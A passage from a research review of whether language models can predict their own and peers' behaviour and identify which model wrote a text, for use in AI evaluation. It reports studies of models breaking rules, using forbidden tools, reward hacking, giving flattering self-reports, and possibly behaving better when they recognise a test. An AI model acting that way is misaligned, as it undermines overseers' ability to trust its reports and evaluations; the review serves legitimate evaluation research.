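On the capability test, a peer only needs a general account of which subjects are hard for models. Even that account is far from complete, since the peers' answers to the generic-agent question have less than half the correlation of the cross-model mean.

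On τ² policy, models share almost no behavior that a general theory could use to make predictions. One model gives in to a customer who demands a forbidden refund and holds firm elsewhere, while another does the reverse. The forecasters saw only the opening of a long conversation, but that alone does not explain their failure, because the cross-model mean comes from complete conversations and it failed too.

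The figure of 0.97 is imprecise because it is based on seven tasks. On the conditions used for tuning, the cross-model mean correlated at +0.32. With any noise ceiling that Blandfort and Pawar accept, that correlation would put the share at roughly 0.80 to 0.90, which is still very high.

The target's record doesn't always help, even when the model-specific share is high. Knowledge of the particular model could have contributed most on τ² policy, but no method supplied it. The analyst had the target's violation rates for other kinds of request and did no better than the generic-agent question. The targets reached only +0.15 with the same record. A model's willingness to break one rule is apparently a poor predictor of its willingness to break another.

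The cross-model mean is the best predictor overall, but it is often unavailable because it requires measuring several other models on the same test. These measurements take many runs. τ² uses eight conversations per task and model, each with up to 40 steps by the agent, and PropensityBench repeats every task scenario under six kinds of pressure. A developer who has already built such a test can usually run the target model on it too. A forecast is most valuable for a situation that nobody has tested, where no cross-model mean exists. Blandfort and Pawar therefore treat the mean as a way to separate behavior that models share from behavior specific to one model, rather than as a standard that every practical method has to beat.

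### Forecasts for a named model

A peer's training data may have included information about the target, so the target's name alone might help it forecast. Each of the six small models answered the description-only questions about all six by name, including itself. On the capability test, their forecasts correlated with the results at +0.16 for themselves and +0.15 for other models. All five peers forecast Llama-3.3-70B better than it forecast itself, with correlations of +0.29 to +0.50 compared with +0.07. On PropensityBench, the models predicted that every named model, including themselves, would practically never use a forbidden tool.

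Claude Sonnet 4 forecast misuse from the models' names alone. Its PropensityBench forecasts for one target correlated at +0.83 with the measured rates, but this does not by itself show that Claude knew that model well, because the target's behavior was the most typical of the pool. Claude's forecasts for the six names correlated with one another at up to +0.82, and across four tests they fit the named model hardly better than the other models, with differences between −0.03 and +0.05.

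When the models saw the exact exam questions, names at first appeared to matter. A model forecast its own results at +0.41 and those of a named peer at +0.21. However, its forecasts about the peer fit its own results better, at +0.28. In reading a question, the forecaster presumably finds out how hard the question is for itself and lets this color the answer, whoever the forecast is about. Cronbach called the corresponding tendency in people assumed similarity. It is a risk for any peer assessment in which the assessor can work through the task itself. (The self-advantage on this test had almost disappeared in the final scoring, at +0.03.)

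### First-person answers are more flattering

A model's forecasts change when it is asked about itself rather than a generic agent. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, forecasts of the model's own behavior were 15 percentage points lower than forecasts for a generic agent, with a confidence interval from 11 to 19. The difference was 9 points when the model saw the exact questions. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, the model's forecasts for itself were 7 points higher when it saw only a description of the test. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive.

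The wording of the question explains part of the difference. In a separate comparison, 72% of individual answers to "would you" questions were exactly 0, against 49% when the same questions were about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar read the zeros as statements of policy about what the model would refuse to do, not estimates of how often the behavior happens. Naming the behavior plainly makes this problem worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to 0 once the description defined it as picking a wrong answer for points.

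First-person answers are not always less accurate for being lower. On reward hacking, those based on a description were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, the two were 42 and 35 points too low, respectively. The generic-agent question has less bias overall mainly because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Its average absolute error is slightly larger than that of the first-person question, at 27 points against 25 with a description and 24 against 23 with the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-agent question over self-report where direct measurement is impossible. This is reasonable for ranking situations by risk, but an evaluator shouldn't treat the answer as an estimate of the actual rate.

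### Scale, and what limits the result

More capable models did not forecast themselves detectably better. On the four tests where the frontier models' behavior varied enough for a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the small models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a useful improvement. With the exact questions, frontier models averaged +0.36 and small ones +0.32. The frontier models' answers fit the small models' behavior about as well as they fit the frontier models' own, which suggests that any gain comes from knowing more about assistants in general.

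There is less evidence on peers as analysts than on self-reports. The main comparison includes only one outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, which was a mid-tier model by mid-2026 standards. A stronger model might extract more from the same record. Many of the per-test correlations also rest on few conditions. With seven tasks, a forecast with no information would often produce a correlation of around 0.4 or -0.4 by chance.

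All nine tests use public material, which the models may have seen in training. That should have made forecasting easier, so it strengthens the negative findings. More seriously, frontier models may have recognized some scenarios as tests and behaved better than they otherwise would. The measured rates would then be the wrong standard for judging forecasts of behavior in everyday use, and Blandfort and Pawar do not control for this.

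Their scoring also leaves out the cases in which a reassuring forecast was right. GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, never used a forbidden tool in the scored PropensityBench scenarios, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. All three configurations had predicted this. Because their rates were all zero and could not be ranked, they were excluded from both the correlations and the bias figures. However, the models that did misbehave had made the same prediction, so an evaluator could not have used it to tell which models were safe.

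### Why forecasts of named agents can succeed

The strongest evidence that knowing a model's name can help predict its behavior comes from forecasts of capability. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had models estimate how often an AI agent succeeds on cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' scores. Each forecast averaged five answers from the same model in different expert roles. Forecasts by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with actual success rates on three benchmarks, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the mean of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

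Most of the gain came from knowing the names of the agents and the benchmark. When the names were hidden, the correlations fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on the Cybench benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. They became negative because the average of the other agents is a little lower when the held-out agent is strong, so a forecaster that stays close to this average tends to rank agents backwards. Memory of published results can't explain the whole effect, because CyberGym came out after both models' training data ended.

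These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar because the two sets of correlations measure different things. Lorenz and Fritz compared agents with one another, mostly on a single overall score, so a forecaster could succeed by knowing which agents are generally stronger. Blandfort and Pawar compared conditions within one model, where that knowledge doesn't help. Forecasters can also consult published rankings of capability, which tends to be higher in newer and larger models. They have no comparable guide to which models yield to insistent customers.

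Scores are harder to predict than their order, even when they measure capability. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had models forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions. The models gave useful indications of which benchmarks were harder but struggled to predict the scores themselves.

Forecasting how a disposition will change is harder still. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if further training on a given dataset would make a target significantly more prone to a failure such as deception or sycophancy. Forecasters received sample test questions, 100 training examples, and a description of the target that included its existing failure rate. The paper scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than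 to one in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Targets forecasting their own changes scored 0.448, but they were weaker models than the outside forecasters.

A simple statistical model did much better, at 0.801. It combined four numbers: how often the failure had increased in earlier training runs, two ratings of how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehavior, and the target's existing failure rate. The ratings came from a language model that searched the dataset, so a peer's reading was useful as one input. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases nearly as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were poor, with a mean squared error of 0.206 against 0.134 for the statistical model. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering 22% would have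 given an error of about 0.17.

### Getting more out of a record

Statistical methods can also predict much of a target's behavior from a record of its past behavior. Za, Panos and Cuhel analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in games of cooperation and competition. With only five to ten calibration scenarios, their method explained 51% of the variation in held-out behavior on average, and up to 70%. This looks far better than the analyst's +0.28, but the analyst had to extrapolate to new exam subjects and kinds of request, which may share less structure than the games do.

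Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each language model for 16 different outputs about the same case, such as a patient who might need a kidney test. Some outputs were probability judgments and others were decisions. A statistical model used a few of these outputs to infer a single number, the language model's apparent degree of belief, and predicted the rest from that number. It ranked the held-out outputs correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but less capable models were much harder to predict. Because the record here includes other answers about the same case, this result shows that capable models answer consistently but doesn't show that their behavior in a new situation is predictable.

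In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 competed against one another and predicted the opponent's next action each turn from the history of play. On an escalation scale that puts a strategic nuclear threat at 850, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression, by 43 points. It is hard to tell how much skill these errors reflect without knowing the average error from assuming that the opponent repeats its last move.

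A predictor can also use the target's own explanations, but the evidence conflicts on whether they help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a separate model predicted a target's answers to altered questions better after reading the target's explanation of its original answer, and this held for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models helped none of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. It suggests that the results differ because the tasks did. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves made strong predictors' predictions worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

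A written trace of the target's reasoning may contain more information than another model can extract by reading it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained forecasters to predict from one trace whether the target would give the same answer again and what would change that answer. These forecasters outperformed strong models that simply read the trace, but they depended on starting from a copy of the target.

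## Whether a model predicts itself better than a peer does

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an outside analyst that read a target model's record predicted the target's behavior better than the target did. But the targets had no practice at predicting themselves, so they may have had useful information that they failed to use. Access to information that an outside observer lacks is called privileged access. If models have it and training can teach them to use it, a peer's account will always be less accurate than the model's own, and evaluators would do better to train models to report on themselves.

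### The cross-training test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the test that most later studies use or adapt. It needs two models, A and B, and goes as follows:

1. The researchers give A thousands of prompts and record its answers.
2. They turn each answer into a question about one of its properties. If A completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the question is what the second character of its output would be, and the correct answer is "u". Asking for a property prevents A from succeeding by simply answering the original prompt.
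3. They train A on these questions and their correct answers.
4. They train B on the same questions and answers, all of which concern A.
5. Both models forecast A's answers to new kinds of prompt.
6. The researchers swap the roles of A and B, to check that the result isn't due to one model being more capable.

A and B have seen the same evidence about A. If that evidence is all that matters, they should forecast equally well.

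Binder and colleagues ran the test on pairs drawn from GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model trained on 30,000 examples and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The properties it had to predict included single characters, whether a number was odd or even, and whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking of two options.

| Target | Own forecasts before training | Own forecasts after training | Other model's forecasts after training |
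|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% correct | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% correct | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was the exception, as its advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

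Two further results support the conclusion that models have privileged access. Training included only each model's most likely answer, yet Llama also learned roughly how likely its other answers were. On one task, the average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the cross-trained model's gap was 21.3 points. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, although it had not been trained again to forecast its own behavior.

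Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes the answer it would give, then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed on long outputs, where models did no better than a fixed guess at predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. It would also limit what the result shows about dispositions, because a model that can run itself on a short prompt has an advantage over outsiders on that prompt even if it has no information about how it tends to act.

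### Where the advantage disappeared

One of their additional experiments tested a disposition directly by having models forecast whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". After training, Llama forecast its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, forecast Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. A fixed guess would have scored 50%, so both models had learned something about Llama's sycophancy, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

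Later papers therefore appear to contradict one another about what Binder and colleagues found. Most cite the work as evidence for privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* cites it as finding none, but refers to experiments in which a hint or a follow-up question might sway the model. Both descriptions are correct for the tasks they refer to. The 2025 conference version helps explain the confusion, because it leaves the sycophancy figures out of its main text and mentions only that models cannot currently detect such biases in their own answers.

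### Similarity as a rival explanation

A model might predict itself well simply because the predictor and the target are very similar. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

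Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure comes from asking the model about the sentences, for example which of the two is better English. The researchers correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. If a model has privileged access to itself, its stated preferences should fit its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy.

They found that a model's statements did not fit its own probabilities statistically significantly better than they fit those of its near-copies or other models in its family. The difference was significant only for unrelated models. All the models judged the sentences better than chance, so they had understood the questions.

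This result is compatible with the findings of Binder and colleagues, whose models also forecast themselves poorly before training, but it identifies a gap in their evidence. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B are very different models, so B's poor forecasts could reflect that difference rather than anything only A can access. A stricter test would use a near-copy of A as B, and none of their pairs were that similar.

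Lindsey (2026) accepts both sets of results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. On this reading, models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but the experiments don't show that a model is aware of its own processing. For peer assessment, awareness matters less than how close a peer can come to the target's accuracy in predicting itself. If similarity explains the advantage, a model from the target's own family could predict the target almost as well as the target does.

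### Forecasting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* applies the cross-training test to the question of which prompt features cause a behavior, which is closer to what evaluators want to know. An investigating agent searched a model's replies for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

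Each forecaster saw the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers avoided borderline cases by counting a claim as true only if the rate changed by at least 50 points and as false only if it changed by at most 15.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained twice, once on 23,944 claims about itself and once on the same number about the other model. On more than 1,300 new claims about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. All four trained versions approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training on either model. So a capable model that reads a conversation carefully can predict a small model about as well as the small model predicts itself after training on thousands of examples of its own behavior.

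The researchers also gave outsiders some of the information that normally only the target has, using three tools that translate a model's internal activity into text or labeled features. For claims about Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.8's area under the ROC curve was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one of the tools added. Their output often described both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Some privileged information may therefore exist in a form that current tools can't extract.

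The negative result for self-training is less secure than it looks. The paper notes that Li and colleagues found privileged access with the same two models in a narrower test, where they planted a hint in the prompt and asked whether removing it would change the answer. The results may differ because any private information helps a model only after it has learned the target's general habits. With such varied behaviors, 23,944 examples may not have been enough to learn them.

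In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also found that models did not consistently predict themselves better than peers did. They scored forecasts by how much they improved on a fixed guess, because always forecasting "no change" looks accurate when a model's answers rarely change.

Zeng and colleagues trained open models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer, then had them forecast one another's behavior. Qwen forecast Llama's behavior better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability mattered more than whose behavior it was. But when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, they found an advantage for models forecasting their own behavior. They conclude that a forecaster's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behavior is its own.

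Even capable models can fail to predict simple changes in their own behavior. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a math problem. After Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten. When shown the edited problem and asked whether their answers would change, both models predicted that they would not.

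### Guessing a model's temperature

A model can also appear to know something about itself when it is only interpreting its own output. Earlier researchers asked a model to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. They treated a correct answer as a simple form of introspection.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this is like showing a patient a thermometer and asking whether he has a fever. He may answer correctly, but so could anyone else who sees the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of finding something out is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

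Two GPT and two Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. Each model also guessed the temperature behind its own sentences and the other models' sentences. The guesses were no better than chance for either, and the models had no advantage on their own sentences.

This experiment shows why a model's correct self-report should be compared with an outsider's answer, but it provides little evidence about dispositions. Temperature is normally applied after the network has computed its word probabilities, so there is no obvious reason the network would have direct access to it. A model could know nothing about its temperature and still have private information about, for example, its willingness to break a rule.

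### What an outsider gains from the target's explanations

If a target does have useful private information, its explanations of its answers might reveal some of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this with seven datasets, mostly real records such as descriptions of heart patients or employees. A target made a yes-or-no judgment about one case and explained it. A predictor then forecast the target's judgment of a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. In most datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

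The study measures the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. Across 18 targets, the average gain for five predictors ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Among the seven subjects, the average gain was highest for diabetes diagnosis (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). The low gain on moral dilemmas matters because that subject is the closest to the dispositions that evaluators worry about.

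Part of the shortfall comes from random variation in the targets' answers, which no explanation can remove. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

The explanations can also mislead. In about 6 to 15% of cases for the ten models with reported figures, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, again killing the men. These targets had no obvious reason to conceal anything, so the results don't show how useful explanations would be from a model trying to hide its behavior.

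To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The target's own explanations were better for every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain, and the substitutes still provided 88 to 95% of the benefit. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time unaided, a 4.3-point advantage in gain adds only about 1.3 points of accuracy.

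Similarity could explain this advantage too. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and a substitute explanation gives the other model's reasons. The test therefore shows that the target's explanation contains some information specific to the target, but not that an outsider who had studied the target's past decisions would lack that information.

### Forecasters trained on reasoning traces

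*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* mainly tested predictions about OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model that writes a long reasoning trace before answering. The researchers trained a copy of the model as the forecaster, using traces labeled with what the original model did in further runs.

The forecasters estimated how often the target would repeat its answer, and how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce that rate. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how well the forecasts match the rank order of the actual results.

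| Forecaster | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the trace | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the trace | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| Same network design, trained from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Untrained target, reading its own trace (better of two setups) | 0.226 | 0.159 |

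The untrained target was by far the worst of the models at predicting its behavior from its own trace. It couldn't turn any private information it may have had into a useful forecast, while larger models made much better forecasts from the same text.

Starting from the target's weights clearly helped, but this is weaker evidence for privileged access than it seems, because the researchers compared it only with starting from random weights, which contain no knowledge of language. A forecaster that started from a different pretrained model might have done just as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the forecaster needed the target's weights in particular or just those of a trained language model.

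The trace helped much more with repeated answers than with removed parts of the prompt. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 on the first task, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 on the second. The forecaster's large lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on repeated answers also depended on the material. The forecaster scored 0.627 to Claude's 0.069 on a set of logic problems, but Claude was slightly ahead on factual claims about Wikipedia material, at 0.607 to 0.580.

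Such a forecaster also needs training data similar to the tasks it will forecast. When the researchers left one of the three datasets out of training, the correlations for repeated answers on that dataset were between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on examples from that dataset improved the correlations, but producing those examples requires running the target on it many times. An evaluator could use a trained forecaster to monitor many similar tasks with little compute, but should not rely on it in a new situation.

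### How much a peer loses by being an outsider

A peer's largest measured disadvantage is on short, specific outputs. In Binder and colleagues' main experiment, peers were 13 to 17 percentage points less accurate than the targets after training. This matters little in practice, because an evaluator who can ask a model what its next word would be can usually give it the prompt and see.

In most comparisons, a model's advantage over its peers in predicting its own dispositions is small or undetectable. Peers matched the model in predicting whether it would abandon an answer, and usually matched it in predicting how an edit would affect its behavior. The main exceptions involve narrow tasks or particular pairs of models, so models may well have a modest advantage in predicting themselves under some conditions. Most of the direct comparisons also used small open models or models from 2024, and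 today's frontier models might benefit more from training to predict themselves.

An evaluator should therefore choose a forecaster more for its general ability and its access to the target's record than for being the target itself. The target's explanations are worth including in that record, as long as the evaluator checks them against the target's behavior.

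## Recognizing which model produced a text

An assessor that reads a target's answers may recognize which model wrote them without being told. It could then apply whatever it has learned about that model, accurate or not, and an assessment meant to be blind would no longer be blind. This can happen only if models write differently enough to be told apart and the assessor can use those differences.

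### The signal in the text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones, on 10,000 answers from each chatbot. It correctly identified which chatbot had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. To find out which features of the answers distinguish the chatbots, the researchers altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

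| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five chatbots |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice accounts for much of the signal. GPT-4o often writes "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often writes "according to" and "based on", and a classifier can detect these habits even in scrambled sentences. Paraphrasing the answers replaces many of these words but lowers accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, so the classifiers must also use what an answer covers and in how much detail. Summarizing the answers removes most of that information, but accuracy is still 58.1%, nearly three times chance.

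Related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) studied such fine distinctions using a simpler statistical classifier and 799 open-ended prompts. Among models from eight families, the classifier identified the author 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Accuracy was still 55.9% after another model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed the openings, endings, formatting, capitals and punctuation. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was only 61% to 72%, against 50% by chance.

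The same study compared three "student" models with the larger "teacher" models they were trained to copy, a process called distillation. The classifier distinguished student from teacher about 75% of the time in one pair, 78% in another, and almost always in the third. A student therefore keeps a recognizable style of its own, but it can also acquire much of its teacher's. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

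A text that resembles ChatGPT's may thus come from a model that learned from ChatGPT. A classifier also has to choose among the models it was trained to recognize. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) treats attribution from text as probabilistic evidence because the signal also depends on the prompt and on the settings that control how a model selects each word.

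Agents can give themselves away without writing anything. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and key presses of 14 models as they answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. Any website could collect these data about its visitors. The researchers scored their classifier with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the guesses naming a model that are right) with recall R (the share of that model's sessions that the classifier finds):

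F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Results for individual models ranged from 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping tasks, to 96.1%, for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. Random guessing would score about 7%. Timing was the most useful clue. Random delays between actions made the classifier less reliable, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely restored its performance.

However, a classifier trained on agents in one harness performed close to chance on the same models in another. Training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The fingerprint is therefore specific to the combination of model and harness, as are agents' behavior profiles.

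### Prompted models in 2025

These classifiers learned from labeled examples, often thousands per model, whereas a judge usually gets only a prompt and a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models of mid-2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could identify a text's author without such examples. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten models then read every text and picked its author from a list of the ten. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

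The guesses were almost unrelated to the true author. The models named a GPT or Claude model 94.0% or 97.7% of the time, depending on the length of the texts, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of them. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%.

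The written reasoning of four models suggests that this failure comes from a reputation bias. These models described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and tended to credit them with any text that seemed well written. They also drew conclusions from the names on the list. One reasoned that a "flash" model might favor speed over depth, and GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. Ignorance of the candidates doesn't explain the failure, since nine of the ten models named their own family correctly every time they were asked who they were. The exception, GLM-4.5, claimed to be Claude in half of its answers.

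Even specific stylistic arguments could be wrong. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y", but the text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that an assessor knows how a model writes.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for an easier task. Nine models read one another's math solutions, code, summaries, conversations and answers about values and politics, then chose among five model families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) or answered that they could not tell. The paper concludes that models reliably recognize their own family, many with over 90% accuracy. But on the math solutions, the GPT models' F1 score for recognizing their own family was only 0.37.

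Both figures can be correct if a model guesses its own family most of the time. Suppose a GPT model answers "GPT" to everything. It then finds every GPT text, so its recall is 100%. But only two of the nine models belong to the GPT family, so if all nine contribute equally, only 22% of its answers are right. Its F1 is

2 × 0.22 × 1 / (0.22 + 1) ≈ 0.36

This is almost exactly the reported score. The Claude and Llama families, which also have two models each, scored 0.34 and 0.33 for themselves on math. Mistral, which has one model, scored 0.21, and constant guessing would give 0.20. The apparent self-recognition could therefore be little more than a tendency to guess one's own family. The DeepSeek models did not show this tendency, scoring 0.18 for their own family, 0.23 for GPT and 0.28 for Claude.

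The study's assessors named the right family 33.8% of the time when the target had come out before their training data ended, compared with 14.9% for later targets. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time, so there is no sign that the assessors recognized the later targets. The gap is consistent with assessors having learned some models' styles from outputs in their training data, although older and newer targets may differ in other ways too.

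### Why the tests disagree

The format of the question greatly affects how accurately models recognize who wrote a text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on their own and others' texts. The study varied whether a model judged one text or compared two, whether the texts appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier replies, and what kind of task had produced them. Models were typically more accurate when they compared two texts and when the texts were in the user's message.

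But a model can do well on pairs without recognizing its own writing, by claiming whichever text is better. St. Amand and colleagues measured the models' general quality by Elo scores, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Models were almost perfectly accurate when the other author was much weaker, and fell below chance when it was stronger. Their results were much the same when they were asked which text was better instead of which one they had written. Across models, the two sets of pairwise results shared 61 to 89% of their variance, depending on the kind of task.

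Some models have a modest ability to recognize their own texts that differences in quality don't explain. In the pairwise test with both texts in the user's message, St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy against an author with the same Elo score, and the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations. But a pairwise test will exaggerate this ability when the competing texts are worse. This may explain the mixed early results that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarizes. One group of researchers found that models could pick out their own texts to some extent, and another found that they simply chose the answer they considered best.

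Labeled examples also help a great deal. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyzed the same political statements in assigned roles, under the same instructions and with prompts that hid the models' identities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the author of each analysis correctly 70.4% of the time, and 99.6% of the time when its prompt included 40 labeled examples. (The paper gives the chance level as 20%, but with four candidates it is 25%.) Llama 3.3 70B scored about 24% without examples, on a smaller sample.

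Dietrich interprets Claude's result partly as self-recognition, because Claude identified 79.1% of its own texts but only 62.2% of GPT-5.2's and 43.6% of Mistral's. However, Claude identified 96.9% of Gemini's, so a distinctive style seems to matter more than whether the assessor wrote the text.

The fixed task probably made recognition easier than it was in the study by Bai and colleagues, whose prompts ranged from creative writing to technical explanation. A model that performs one narrow task repeatedly tends to reuse the same wording. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), Dietrich reports that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in nearly all its analyses. A judge that reads many outputs from one system could learn such a phrase quickly.

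### Models from late 2026

The near-chance results are out of date for the strongest models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five frontier models read one text at a time and had to name the model that wrote it, with no candidate list, examples or web access. The prompt required them to list their observations, with quotations, and weigh the evidence.

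| Assessor | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

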